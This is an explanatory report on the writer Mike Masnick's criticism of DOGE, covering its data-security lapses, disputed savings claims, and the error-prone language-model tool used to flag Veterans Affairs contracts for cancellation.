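# Mike Masnick on DOGE and the use of AI in the US federal government

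## Who is Mike Masnick, and what was DOGE?

Mike Masnick is an American writer on technology and law who founded the blog Techdirt and still edits it. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) was a cost-cutting body that President Donald Trump set up in January 2025 and that the public came to associate with the businessman Elon Musk. Masnick attacked DOGE throughout 2025 and into 2026 over its legality, its handling of personal data, its claimed savings and its use of artificial intelligence (AI). At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to former members of the military, DOGE used an AI tool to pick out contracts to cancel. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds humanities research and public projects, DOGE staff used the chatbot ChatGPT to sort grants. Masnick uses such tools every working day, so he objects to how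 DOGE used them.

### Techdirt and its turn to politics

USENIX, an association for computing professionals, lists Masnick as founder and editor of Techdirt and founder of the Copia Institute, a Silicon Valley think tank. In August 2026, the month Techdirt turned 29, Masnick said in a comment on the site that he had written 53,000 of its 86,000 posts. Other people wrote the rest, so an opinion on the site is not always Masnick's. Techdirt's posts on the foreign aid agency USAID, for example, include pieces by Timothy Geigner on DOGE's cuts.

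A typical Masnick post quotes long passages from a court ruling or another outlet's report and argues between them, with jokes and a lot of swearing. Readers have to separate the evidence from his opinions. Some of his work is first-hand. For a post on the NEH grants, he watched hours of video of DOGE staff testifying under oath, though the technology outlet 404 Media published first and he also drew on its account. Someone else normally reads each post before it is published. Masnick has said this person mostly looks for typos but also checks whether the argument makes sense.

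Early in Trump's second term, some readers asked why Techdirt, a site about copyright, patents and online speech, was now writing so much about the government. Masnick answered in *Why Techdirt Is Now A Democracy Blog (Whether We Like It Or Not)*, which Roush (2025) covered for a media news site on March 4 in *Why Techdirt is now covering democracy*. Technology reporters had watched Musk buy Twitter in the name of free speech and then ban journalists from it. Masnick thought they recognised the same method in Washington while political reporters were still covering events as a contest between parties. He also argued that Silicon Valley had grown out of dependable courts, universities that share research, and stable markets, so anyone who covers innovation has reason to care about those institutions. He quoted Steven Levitsky, a political scientist who studies how democracies collapse, who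 admitted that he had no model for Musk and said, "We don't know what he's going to do with data."

The claim about experience makes Masnick's own profession look good. He also openly takes a side in the post, calling anyone who cannot see the destruction "willfully ignorant or just plain stupid". His later posts on DOGE are not neutral reporting, and he does not present them as such.

### How Trump made DOGE

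Trump announced DOGE after the 2024 election, with Musk and the former presidential candidate Vivek Ramaswamy as its leaders. Ramaswamy left almost immediately. The original plan was for an advisory body outside government, but Washington Technology's *Trump signs order setting up DOGE with a focus on government tech* (2025) explained that Trump instead took the quicker option of renaming an existing White House team. The US Digital Service became the United States DOGE Service, keeping the initials USDS. Barack Obama's administration had created the team to lend engineers to federal agencies after the botched launch of the health insurance site HealthCare.gov.

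The order that did this, Executive Order 14158, appeared in the Federal Register as *Establishing and Implementing the President's "Department of Government Efficiency"* (2025). The short order put a temporary organisation inside the renamed service, with an end date of July 4, 2026, and required every agency head to set up a DOGE team of at least four people, typically a leader, an engineer, a human resources specialist and a lawyer. Its stated purpose was to modernise federal technology and software. It does not mention layoffs, cancelled contracts or AI.

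However, the order told agencies to give USDS "full and prompt access to all unclassified agency records", and to their software and computer systems, as far as the law allowed. It overrode earlier presidential orders that blocked this access, and required "rigorous data protection standards". Further orders in February 2025 gave DOGE a role in cutting staff, repealing regulations and reviewing contracts and grants for termination. By the start of March, federal workers had received an email asking "What did you do last week?" and the administration had fired 18F, a team of government software developers.

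It is hard to say how many people worked for DOGE. The best count is in *DOGE* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO found that 206 people held DOGE posts in the Executive Office of the President between January 2025 and January 2026. That figure is a poor guide to how many people made DOGE's cuts. It leaves out members of agency teams who had no post in the Executive Office, and ten of the 25 agencies that GAO asked had not supplied the information by late July 2026. It also counts every employee of the renamed Digital Service, presumably including engineers who joined before Trump returned to office.

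### The dispute over Musk's role

Amy Gleason was officially the head of USDS, as acting administrator, from February 18, 2025. For the four weeks before that, no one had been publicly named as its head. A journalist at Lawfare, a site on law and national security, recalled realising that even the government's lawyers did not know who was in charge. Musk was formally a senior adviser in the White House and a special government employee, a temporary status limited to 130 days' work a year. In February 2025 Trump said that Musk led DOGE, while the Justice Department told a court that he did not.

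The contradiction mattered because the Constitution's Appointments Clause requires Senate approval for the most powerful federal officials, and Musk never had it. If he was giving orders rather than advice, people who lost jobs or funding could argue that those orders were unlawful.

USAID employees and contractors made that argument before Judge Theodore Chuang in Maryland. In March 2025 he found that Musk had "firm control over DOGE", Fortune (2025) reported, and cited Musk's boast of having fed USAID "into the wood chipper". Chuang made the finding in a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues. An appeals court suspended the injunction later that month. In August Chuang refused to dismiss the case and said Musk had been DOGE's "de facto administrator" at the time.

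Masnick covered the August ruling on Techdirt in *Judge Not Buying DOJ’s Claim That Elon Wasn’t Running DOGE* (2025). He opens by saying the judge recognised "the reality" that Musk "absolutely was DOGE". Further down, he correctly adds that this was "not a factual finding", since a judge ruling on a motion to dismiss takes the plaintiffs' allegations as true and decides only whether they would amount to a case. Kel McClanahan, a lawyer with his own suits against DOGE, learned of the ruling through Techdirt's Cathy Gellis and told his judges, more carefully, that the plaintiffs had "sufficiently alleged" that Musk was in charge. The post is typical of Masnick's method in that its headline claim is somewhat stronger than the ruling and the necessary caveat comes a few paragraphs later.

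The courts have still not answered the question. On March 4, 2026, an appeals court voted 2–1 to stop the USAID plaintiffs from questioning Musk under oath, according to Bloomberg Government's *Elon Musk Deposition Blocked by Appeals Court in DOGE Fight* (2026). The majority held that Chuang had been wrong to find that the plaintiffs had no other way to get the information. Later that month, in a separate case brought by states and nonprofits, Judge Tanya Chutkan allowed the Appointments Clause claim against Musk and a claim that DOGE had acted without lawful authority to proceed, Gizmodo reported. She dismissed other parts of the suit. *Court advances lawsuit against DOGE* (King, 2026) notes Chutkan's view that the project was still having effects after Musk left.

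GAO named four leaders: Gleason, Musk, White House budget director Russell Vought, and Steve Davis, a senior adviser at USDS. Vought told Congress in June 2025 that Davis had led the service.

### What became of DOGE

Musk and Davis left in May 2025. In November Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, told Reuters that DOGE "doesn't exist", then wrote on X that it might lack central leadership but its principles were "alive and well". In December two federal employees told Fortune (2025) that DOGE was still at work.

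The temporary organisation reached its end date on July 4, 2026. DOGE's website went offline with a message that the "formal mission" was over and the campaign against waste would continue, according to Fox Business' *DOGE website deactivates after reaching self-termination deadline* (2026). DOGE claimed to have saved $215 billion, far less than the $2 trillion Musk had once promised, and Masnick and others dispute much of the accounting behind its claims. Vought told Congress there would be no closing report, according to *DOGE self-deletes on July 4th* (Bogardus and Waldman, 2026).

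USDS continued, because Trump's order ended only the temporary organisation inside it. Gleason said in June 2026 that the service was still largely pursuing the old Digital Service's mission. Several of DOGE's better-known staff had moved to the National Design Studio, a White House team that redesigns government websites, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *DOGE was supposed to be dead. Its remnants are everywhere* (2026) described others still in place across the government. According to GAO, at least 128 of the 206 people in its figures had left their posts in the Executive Office by the end of January 2026, but they had not necessarily left the government.

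DOGE's records are still in dispute. Administration officials say that USDS keeps its records under the law for the president's own offices, not the one that covers most agencies. In October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a watchdog group's case for access to DOGE records, as CBS News reported in *Supreme Court takes up dispute over watchdog group's bid*.

### Language models, and what Masnick makes of them

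The AI in this story is mostly large language models, such as ChatGPT and Musk's Grok, which have learned from a vast amount of text which words are likely to follow which. The user types an instruction, called a prompt, and the model builds its answer piece by piece. Likely wording is often true but isn't guaranteed to be, and a model can produce a false statement in the same confident tone as a correct one. This is usually called hallucination.

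In an invented example, an agency pays a firm $60,000 a year to inspect the boilers in its laboratories. An official gives a model the first page of the contract, which describes the work only as "technical consulting", and asks whether the contract is essential. The model's answer is to cancel it, because staff could do the consulting themselves and save $600,000. That figure is a hallucination, since it appears nowhere in the contract. The advice to cancel is also bad, because the official provided only one page and never defined "essential". A contracting officer who reads the whole file, knows that boilers need inspecting and has the authority to keep the contract would catch both mistakes. Human review means a check like this, rather than a manager signing off 500 such answers in an afternoon.

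In April 2024, months before DOGE became known, Masnick described on Techdirt how he used Lex, a word processor with a built-in language model, to criticise his drafts. He asked it to mark them from 0 to 3 on six points, such as whether the piece made the strongest possible argument. He cared little about two of the points, humour and the chance of going viral, but kept them partly to make sure the tool would give low marks. He rejected many of its suggestions, and a human editor still read the result. In the same post he called most uses of generative AI terrible, especially attempts to replace journalists.

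He tested that last opinion early in 2026 by giving a model ten of his favourite articles, a guide to his style, a court ruling and a long prompt, and asking for a finished post. He reported on Techdirt that the draft was "decent", but that fixing it would probably have used up any time it saved. He still writes the articles himself, but by August 2026 he had built an editing tool that checks his drafts against his sources and has one component used only to attack his argument.

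Masnick's sharpest criticism is of forcing people to use AI. In a 2026 Techdirt post about chief executives who order their staff to use it, he calls the tools "powerful and important" but says that nobody who is forced to use them will learn to use them well. He agrees with Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box, that AI easily impresses bosses because they are so far removed from the last stage of the work. They see a contract that a model has drafted, but someone else has to check the terms. In another post, he distinguishes software he makes for himself, where a fault means a muddled task list, from software that millions of people depend on, which needs security audits and proper testing. A program that helps decide whose contract or grant the government cancels surely belongs in the second category.

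Some of his readers think he is far too friendly to AI. One commenter called it a fascist project, and another warned that an AI editor would wear away his voice. Masnick replied that people can use the same tools to free themselves from the big technology companies. His evidence that AI improves his writing is thin. He reports that readers respond better to the posts it has reviewed, but he gives no figures. Still, it would be hard to attribute his attacks on DOGE to a dislike of AI.

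His fullest treatment of AI at DOGE came in February and March 2026, not in 2025. The likely reason is evidence, because the lawsuit over the NEH grants had by then brought out the prompt that DOGE used and sworn testimony from the man who wrote it. His posts and podcasts with AI as a main subject include:

- **April 2024:** how he uses Lex to edit his drafts.
- **August 2024:** a Techdirt podcast with Lex's founder, Nathan Baschez, on AI as a tool for writers.
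- **June 2025:** a personal task manager that he built with an AI coding tool.
- **Early 2026:** the test of whether a model could write a Techdirt post.
- **February 2026:** the court filings on ChatGPT and the NEH grants.
- **March 2026:** two further Techdirt posts on the NEH case, one about the videos of the testimony and one about the ruling that refused to suppress them.
- **During 2026:** building personal software with AI, a study aid that his 12-year-old made, and chief executives who overrate the technology.
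- **August 2026:** an update on his editing tool.

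## What did Masnick say about AI, federal workers and their data?

On Saturday, February 22, 2025, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) emailed federal workers to ask for about five bullet points on what they had done that week, due by midnight on Monday. The email did not mention dismissal, but Musk wrote on X that he would take silence as a resignation. Masnick responded on Techdirt with *Musk’s Big Accomplishment This Weekend Was Apparently Throwing The Entire Federal Government Into Chaos*. Most of the post is about bad management. He points out that the email also went to judges and court clerks, who don't work for the executive branch, and that the crew of a submerged submarine would struggle to answer it. Several agencies run by Trump's allies told their staff not to reply.

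Near the end, Masnick discusses a screenshot Musk had sent Trump of someone asking Grok, his company's chatbot, to make up a list of accomplishments. Trump posted it on Truth Social, and Musk reposted it to show how easy the task was. Masnick said the two men were comfortable with "artificial accountability" in place of real oversight, and he found it alarming that neither seemed worried about "federal employees feeding their work details into private commercial AI systems".

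The first conclusion is sound. A manager asks for an account of someone's work to learn whether the work is getting done. If a chatbot with no information about the job can write an acceptable account, the manager learns nothing from receiving one. Musk more or less conceded this when he wrote that the standard for passing was "to type some words and press send", since meeting it shows only that someone is at the keyboard.

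The second is much weaker. The screenshot was a taunt aimed at people who complained about the email, and neither man told workers to use Grok. Asking a chatbot to invent five accomplishments also reveals very little, perhaps a job title. Someone who wanted a convincing list would have to describe real work, so the risk exists, but Masnick gives no example of a worker who did this. He nevertheless writes that Musk was "actively encouraging" it, and one reposted joke is weak evidence for that.

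### Who read the replies?

Masnick was writing about AI composing the answers. On the day of the deadline, three people with knowledge of the system told NBC that DOGE planned to have AI read them. According to NBC Bay Area's *DOGE will use AI to assess the responses of federal workers*, a language model would decide whether each person's work was "mission-critical". The sources said this was why the email had asked workers not to send links or attachments. OPM did not immediately say whether people would check the model's decisions.

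Musk denied it. "No LLM needed here," he wrote, according to Baio's *DOGE could use AI to assess federal employees's responses*, and he described the email as a check that the employee "had a pulse". OPM told agencies the same day that replies were voluntary. Officials also said that nothing was being done with the answers, according to Straight Arrow News' *White House ends Musk, DOGE demand that federal workers justify their jobs*.

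That last statement is hard to reconcile with what OPM's own auditors found. OPM Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Office of Personnel Management's Government-Wide Email System* (2025) describes a specialist's workstation with scripts that sent the emails and analysed the responses. But that analysis could have been as simple as counting who answered, so this is not evidence that a language model judged anyone's job. The claim about AI still rests on anonymous descriptions of a plan.

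OPM dropped the exercise in August 2025. CBS News reported in *Trump administration officially ends "5 things" emails for federal employees* that OPM's director, Scott Kupor, said the office would no longer "manage the five things process nor utilize it internally". He added that managers had other ways of knowing what their staff were doing, which had been one of Masnick's objections in February.

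### The technologists who left

A week after the email, the administration fired 18F, the team that had built the government's login service, login.gov, and Direct File, a free system for filing taxes. Musk had already laid off about a third of the US Digital Service, and a third of those who remained then resigned in protest. In Techdirt's *Musk Fires The People Actually Doing What DOGE Pretends To Do*, one of his better arguments about DOGE, Masnick wrote that anyone who wanted efficient government would have started with these people. Removing them left newcomers running systems that DOGE did not understand, with fewer experts around "who might point out their mistakes".

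Masnick also accused DOGE of ignoring security, relying on letters from staff who had resigned or been fired. The Digital Service staff who resigned described 15-minute interviews on January 21 with visitors wearing White House badges, several of whom would not give their names and asked about political loyalty. The 18F team wrote that DOGE members and political appointees had "demanded and took access" to sensitive systems shortly before the team was fired. They said some colleagues resigned rather than grant access and others were shut out of work chats. The two groups gave similar accounts from direct experience, but they had just lost or left their jobs, and the passages Masnick quotes do not identify the systems or the precautions.

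Masnick ended with three questions for judging whether someone is serious about making government efficient:

1. Do they talk to the people who are already making it more efficient?
2. Do they look at what already works and try to expand it?
3. Do they respect basic security protocols that protect Americans' data?

The test is useful because an outsider can answer these questions without waiting years for audited savings. But it measures a team's method, not its results, and whether a team consults the existing experts doesn't determine whether it finds real waste. The third question is the hardest to argue with, because it doesn't depend on how good the existing staff were.

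One of Masnick's regular critics in the comments said it was unfair to compare 18F with DOGE because 18F built public websites while DOGE tracked spending. That objection fits what DOGE did better than its official purpose, since Trump ordered it to modernise federal technology and software, which was also 18F's work. On a smaller point, Masnick goes too far when he says 18F cost taxpayers nothing because agencies paid for its services, since the agencies' money also came from taxpayers.

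### AI at the Education Department

The 18F post mentions AI only in a jibe about memes. But Thomas Shedd, the former Tesla engineer who ran 18F's parent division, already had plans for AI. In February 2025 he told staff that the division would be a "centralized place" to collect government contracts for AI to analyse. The Washington Post obtained a recording, and its account appears in the Daily Herald's *Elon Musk’s DOGE is feeding sensitive federal data into AI*.

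The same article contains the best early evidence that DOGE was putting government data into AI tools. Two people with knowledge of its work at the Education Department said that its staff had fed AI software internal financial data and personal details of people who manage grants. They reached the software through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and used it to examine everything the department paid out, from contracts to travel expenses. The software had already helped pick out dozens of contracts as possible cuts. Masnick's posts on the email and on 18F do not mention any of this.

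Madi Biedermann, a spokeswoman for the department, replied that the DOGE representatives were federal employees with the required security clearances and background checks. "There is nothing inappropriate or nefarious going on," she said.

Her answer deals with unauthorised access to data, but not with exposure through an AI tool, where data reach the company that operates the tool. A fully cleared employee can cause that kind of exposure by pasting a payroll file into a chatbot, and someone can steal the same file without using AI. Clearances and system logs help with unauthorised access. To limit exposure through AI tools, an agency needs rules about which tools staff may use and a contract that limits what the provider can keep.

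The Post's report is evidence that an AI tool may have exposed data, though nobody has shown that data leaked. Its reporters could not establish whose model DOGE was using, and a model inside a cloud account that the department controls is a far smaller risk than a consumer chatbot. The article also describes harm that did not require AI. DOGE used the department's training records to place about 100 people on paid leave, most of whom had signed up for a single diversity course.

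In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Beyer, members of Congress cited reports that a DOGE staffer who also worked at SpaceX had built an assistant for his colleagues on Musk's Grok-2 model and hosted it on his own external website. This is closer to Masnick's fear about private AI than the screenshot was, since the assistant was intended for DOGE's own staff and Musk's company made the model. However, the lawmakers were relying on press reports, which showed that the tool existed but not what anyone had typed into it.

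The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal property and purchasing, took a more conventional approach by giving workers a custom chatbot called GSAi. Nolan (2025) reports in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot* that about 1,500 workers had it by March 2025, and that the GSA told them in an internal memo not to enter nonpublic information. So at least one agency had recognised the danger Masnick described and written a rule against it.

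### What came out about data security

Masnick wrote about the subject again in early 2026, in a long retrospective on DOGE. He called the data security violations "perhaps most alarming" of all its failures, ahead of savings claims that he considered largely false. Much of his material came from a staff report by the House Oversight Democrats. He warned Techdirt readers that DOGE's defenders would dismiss the report as partisan, and pointed them to the inspector general and the Justice Department instead. Hardly any of this evidence concerns AI, and nearly all of it is about access to data or what people did with it.

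At OPM, the auditors found that senior managers had overridden security and privacy controls so that they could email the whole workforce quickly. The system was running four days after new leaders arrived. OPM had no procedure for handling sensitive replies, so it could not tell whether any contained classified information, and it was unclear whether everyone who could read them had the right clearance. In his February 2025 post, Masnick had quoted Sean Keveney, a lawyer at the health department, complaining that he had "received no assurances" about protecting the replies. Keveney was right, and his warning about the inbox has held up much better than Masnick's own warning about Grok.

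OPM rejected the findings, arguing that its chief information officer had the authority to approve the system himself and that emailing all employees would be "an entirely routine task" almost anywhere else. It had already shut the system down by the time it replied. Masnick wrote that the inspector general had found DOGE employees flouting cybersecurity and privacy laws, but in their summary the auditors blamed "OPM senior management" and did not mention DOGE. He also repeated claims from the Democrats' report about possible Russian and Chinese access to OPM servers, which were suspicions rather than findings.

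Masnick quoted an internal threat analysis which warned that DOGE's access might be the greatest insider threat the Treasury's payments bureau had ever faced. That warning was a forecast, and there is better evidence in court filings noted by KrebsOnSecurity (2025). They show that Marko Elez, a DOGE employee, broke Treasury security policy by sending a spreadsheet of names and payment information to GSA officials. In February 2025 Judge Jeanette Vargas barred DOGE from sensitive Treasury systems, citing its "chaotic and haphazard approach" and a realistic danger of disclosure. Neither the spreadsheet incident nor the injunction depended on an AI tool, since the first involved improper sharing by someone with access and the second was meant to prevent disclosure.

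The claims about the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which handles disputes between employers and unions, are more dramatic and less certain. Daniel Berulis, who worked in its IT department, told Congress in April 2025 that DOGE staff had arrived in March and asked that their activity not be logged. They then appeared to switch off monitoring tools and delete records, according to NPR's *A whistleblower’s disclosure details how DOGE may have taken sensitive labor data* (2025). Berulis also reported log-in attempts from a Russian internet address. The system blocked the attempts, but whoever made them had the correct username and password for a new DOGE account, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

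The NLRB denied the breach, and its officials said DOGE first contacted them on April 15, which contradicts Berulis's account of March. GAO's *Department of Government Efficiency* (2026), published after Masnick's look back, covers part of the dispute. Two DOGE staff joined the board on April 16, 2025 and asked for access to all seven of its human resources systems. They never collected their laptops, and GAO found no sign-ins by them up to July 25. GAO left out everything before April 16 because the board's inspector general was investigating that period, so its report neither confirms nor refutes Berulis's account.

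Masnick wrote that a whistleblower had reported DOGE sending "enormous amounts of sensitive case information" to unknown recipients, and that companies such as SpaceX could use it. He attributes the claim properly but leaves out the denial. The SpaceX point comes from labour lawyers who told NPR (2025) what a company with a case before the board might learn from the files, but they did not say that SpaceX had them. If the whistleblower, Berulis, is right, this was unauthorised access and possibly theft, and again AI was not involved.

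The government has admitted the most about DOGE's conduct at the Social Security Administration. In August 2025, Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, complained that DOGE members had put the data of more than 300 million Americans at risk. Government Accountability Project's *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025) explains that he learned of the lapses through reports from others. In January 2026, Justice Department lawyers corrected earlier testimony to a court, disclosing that DOGE staff had shared data for ten days in March 2025 through Cloudflare, an outside service the agency had not approved. The agency could not determine what data they had shared. One staffer had also emailed the Department of Homeland Security a locked file, probably containing the names and addresses of about 1,000 people, and copied Steve Davis. Michigan Public's *The Trump administration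 admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026) reports that some of the team's conduct may have broken a court order of March 20, 2025. The Supreme Court lifted a later injunction in June 2025, so not all of DOGE's access was unlawful.

The lawyers also revealed that a DOGE staffer had signed a "Voter Data Agreement" with a political group that wanted to overturn election results. Techdirt's *DOJ Admits DOGE Team Caught Sharing Social Security Data With Election Denier Group* covered this, but its headline is wrong about what the department admitted. The agency had "not yet seen evidence" that the group received any data, according to the filing as quoted by AARP, an advocacy group for older Americans. Masnick's look back is more careful and mentions only the signed agreement.

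In March 2026 The Washington Post (2026) reported a further complaint, about a former DOGE engineer who had moved to a government contractor. He allegedly told colleagues that he had Social Security data on a thumb drive, wanted to "sanitize" it for use at the company, and expected a presidential pardon if this proved illegal. The databases cover more than 500 million living and dead people. Techdirt treated the story as the predictable result of giving DOGE free access, but also printed the denials. The engineer's lawyer denied all the allegations, and both the Social Security Administration and the contractor said they had looked and found nothing to confirm them. The engineer was authorized to access the data while at DOGE, so a clearance check would not have stopped him. The agency's inspector general was still investigating when the story appeared.

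## How reliable was AI in reviewing federal contracts?

In Techdirt's *It’s Easy To Save Billions In Taxpayer Funds* (2025), Masnick disputed the savings DOGE claimed on its new web page, the "Wall of Receipts". The page claimed $55 billion, he wrote, but its own documents added up to only about $16 billion. Half of that came from a single contract that DOGE listed at $8 billion but that was worth $8 million. The government had already paid $2.5 million of it, so cancelling the rest could save at most $5.5 million.

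The mistake had an ordinary cause, since an early record of the contract gave its value as $8 billion. Officials had corrected that record weeks before. More damagingly, when reporters pointed out the mismatch, DOGE removed a screenshot showing the right value and linked to the outdated record. Masnick thought this was deliberate, and it is hard to think of an innocent reason for it.

Masnick returned to DOGE's claimed savings in early 2026 in Techdirt's *DOGE Didn’t Cut Government Waste. It Was Government Waste*. He relied heavily on The New York Times, which had checked the 40 largest savings on DOGE's list and found that only 12 appeared accurate and that the 13 largest were all wrong. In many cases DOGE had lowered a contract's ceiling, the most the government could spend on it, and counted the whole difference as money saved. One defence analyst compared this to lowering the limit on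 a credit card.

Masnick also emphasizes that federal spending rose while DOGE was operating. The increase shows how far Musk fell short of his promise to cut $1 trillion, but DOGE could still have saved money, since higher pension or interest payments can raise total spending while an agency makes real cuts elsewhere.

Federal auditors later confirmed the general picture, though more cautiously. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) reported that DOGE's "Wall of Receipts" page listed $110 billion in savings by July 2026, about half of the $215 billion DOGE claimed overall, and that some of the estimates were wrong or lacked evidence. One entry claimed $1.76 billion from a military health technology contract. According to Defense News (2026), DOGE had agreed that the contract should continue, but the entry stayed up.

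Even a real cancellation saves less than it seems if the agency still needs the work. The Department of Homeland Security claimed to have saved about $10.5 billion by ending nearly 440 contracts, mostly for IT, but spent $1.7 billion in the same year on other contracts to meet the same needs, according to FedScoop's *DOGE, DHS axed IT contracts to save money*.

Nobody has shown that AI caused any of these errors. Freking (2026) covered GAO's findings under the headline *DOGE seems to have hallucinated government savings*, and "hallucinated" is a word used for AI errors. But people can also misread a contract record or leave a false entry online without using AI.

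### How the VA tool worked

The best-documented case of AI reviewing contracts comes from the VA. Masnick does not appear to have written about it, so it serves here as a test of his argument. Most of the evidence comes from the investigative newsroom ProPublica, which published its findings in June 2025. A source had given its reporters an SD card containing the code and at least some results from early runs, according to GIJN's *How ProPublica Exposed a Flawed AI Tool ‘Munching’ Hundreds of Veteran Contracts*.

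In February 2025 Trump gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts and grants. The Spokesman-Review reported that DOGE had also told the VA to cut 10% of its $67 billion in contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer who founded the online sales platform Gumroad, joined DOGE's team at the VA on March 17. He had no experience in government or health care and no formal training in AI. He finished the first version of his contract-review tool on his second day, using AI to help write the code. He told ProPublica that reviewing 90,000 contracts in the time allowed was impossible "unless you write some code. But even then it's not really possible."

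The tool worked in four steps:

1. The program cut each contract down to its first 10,000 characters, which is only the first few pages.
2. A language model extracted the basic details, such as the supplier, the purpose and the total value. The prompt told it to write "Not found" for anything missing.
3. The model went through the same pages again and decided whether the contract was "munchable", Lavingia's word for one that the VA could cancel.
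4. Lavingia put the munchable contracts at the top of a list and gave it to VA employees.

The Orlando Advocate's *DOGE Developed Error-Prone AI Tool to “Munch” Veterans Affairs Contracts*, a reprint of ProPublica's analysis, includes long extracts from the prompt. The prompt classified contracts mostly by how directly they involved patient care. Direct care, such as a bedside nurse, was safe, and so were necessary consultants whose work the VA could not do itself. Contracts were "munchable" if they were "multiple layers removed from veterans care", related to DEI, or for services that the VA's own employees could easily take over.

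The prompt did not define DEI, explain what makes a consultant necessary, or give the model any information about which contracts the law requires. It also contradicted itself in places. It protected the "maintenance of critical medical equipment" but marked "healthcare technology management" as munchable, although in hospitals that phrase usually means maintaining medical equipment.

### What the tool got wrong

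The model marked several contracts for internet service at VA offices as munchable. Its instructions were to keep IT that directly supported patient care, but to mark anything several steps away from the patient as munchable. They also listed basic IT support among the jobs that VA staff could do. The model's output gave two reasons for its decision: internet service was "multiple layers removed from direct clinical patient care", and the VA could probably provide it in-house. The first reason follows the instructions fairly well, since they covered how close a service was to patient care but not whether the VA could function without it. The second is silly, because an office can't easily become its own internet provider.

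Another contract covered the maintenance of ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely. The model returned "Not found" for every detail and still labeled the contract munchable because it found no evidence of direct clinical support. The extracts ProPublica published include no option for the model to give an undecided answer.

The model also did not follow clear instructions. The prompt exempted audits and compliance reviews, but ProPublica found that the model flagged many of them. In one case it described the work as "essential to ensuring accurate medical records and billing" but recommended cancelling it.

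The model's worst numerical error was valuing about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, when some were worth as little as $35,000. Sometimes it had an outdated version of the contract, and sometimes it picked up an unrelated number from the page. The correct values were available in USASpending, a public database. Adding up the model's values would also have exposed the error, since 1,100 contracts at $34 million come to about $37 billion, more than half the value of all the VA's contracts.

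The tool flagged more than 2,000 contracts in total. Its dollar values were clearly unreliable, but it is less clear how often it was wrong about what to cancel. ProPublica found many bad recommendations, and the half-dozen experts it consulted all called the script flawed. But its articles don't give an overall error rate or compare the tool with contracting staff given the same pages and deadline.

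### Did people check the list?

Lavingia told ProPublica, "I would never recommend someone run my code and do what it says." He said he had too little time and had to use an older OpenAI model because the VA already had a contract for it. VA staff later corrected the wrong dollar values, he said, and nobody cancelled a contract "without human review". He also published his code, with Musk's approval, so that outsiders could inspect and improve it. Nextgov's *VA-based DOGE associate gets ‘the boot’ after publicly discussing his work* (2025) reports that he built several prototypes but never got permission to put into production anything he thought would improve people's lives.

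VA press secretary Pete Kasperowicz defended the review, calling it a "commonsense precedent" and saying that the VA would not cancel services to veterans without a contingency plan. He told ProPublica that decisions rested on "careful and methodical multilevel reviews" by VA employees, including the experts responsible for each contract. The VA said it had ended nearly 600 contracts.

That total is weak evidence about the tool. The Department of Veterans Affairs announced 585 cancellations on March 3, 2025, two weeks before Lavingia started work, so his code can't have selected them. ProPublica did find at least two dozen cancelled contracts on the tool's list, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device used in developing cancer treatments, but VA officials may have had other reasons for ending them. The tool's effect on veterans could therefore be small, and nobody has established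 its size.

Many VA employees told ProPublica that the process was so opaque that they couldn't tell who made the final decision to end a contract. Before Lavingia arrived, some had only a few hours to defend a contract that DOGE wanted to cancel, and one internal email limited the justification to 255 characters. These accounts make the official description of careful reviews harder to believe, though they don't prove that staff approved Lavingia's list without checking it.

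On June 13, 2025, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the VA's inspector general to investigate. In their letter, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), they named Lavingia and asked who had approved his code, how he had protected personal data and whether the use of AI had broken any rules. Committee staff had examined more than 650 cancelled contracts and concluded that most were for veterans' services or critical operations, such as nursing home care and boiler maintenance. The senators also wrote that the VA had first drawn up a list of more than 870 cancellations, then paused some after the list leaked.

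The inspector general reported in September 2026 that the VA had terminated 435 contracts worth about $1.1 billion, out of 2,210 that the office reviewed (Mordowanec, 2026, *VA Urged by DOGE to Cut 435 Programs Last Year*). The department had originally reported $120.9 billion (Oliverio, 2026, *VA terminated $1.1 billion in contracts after DOGE requests, watchdog finds*).

Bureaucracy Times' *The $21 Billion Contract That Was Worth $74 Million* (2026) explains part of the gap. A VA dashboard had miscalculated contract values, and the officials who compiled the lists for Congress did not know the terminology. One list also counted about 1,300 contract actions that had ended normally, including orders for prosthetics and wheelchair ramps. An official told the inspector general that DOGE representatives "wanted to claim credit for any contracts that ended". These errors were much larger than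 those in Lavingia's spreadsheet, and the report attributed them to the dashboard and to people.

The inspector general's findings on human review are worse for the VA. On February 21, 2025, officials had less than 11 hours to review 1,049 contract actions, get senior approval and report back. Some offices did not finish, but VA advisers and DOGE representatives ordered the terminations to go ahead. The VA had a sensible questionnaire that asked whether each contract provided direct care or needed skills the department couldn't hire, but staff had no time to use it properly.

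Heckman (2026), in *VA's contracting crackdown gave some staff hours to do hundreds of reviews*, adds that staff generally followed the rules for terminating contracts. This doesn't show whether the cuts were wise, because an official can follow those rules and still end a contract that a hospital needs. VA officials said the terminations had "no negative impact". The findings that Bureaucracy Times describes don't answer the senators' questions about Lavingia's code, and the report made no recommendations.

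### Were DOGE's aims the problem, or its use of AI?

In *DOGE’s Flops Shouldn’t Spell Doom for AI in Government*, published on Schneier on Security in September 2025, security technologist Bruce Schneier and data scientist Nathan Sanders argued that people should not give up on AI in government because of DOGE. They blame "the aims of the people behind" the machines. With other aims, they write, agencies could use AI to translate public services, do a first check of the documents in disability claims, or handle routine work for immigration judges. They say DOGE should have coordinated the thousands of AI projects that agencies were already exploring, with a public explanation of how each one met common principles, as in Canada. They also want independent inspectors backed by law, since officials' assurances that a system is objective are worth little.

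The VA prompt supports them on one important point, because its list of "clarifications based on past analysis errors" covers only contract types that the model had failed to flag. Lavingia guessed that someone at DOGE had told him an earlier version was "not being aggressive enough". A team that wanted to find out which contracts were wasteful would also have corrected the model for flagging too many.

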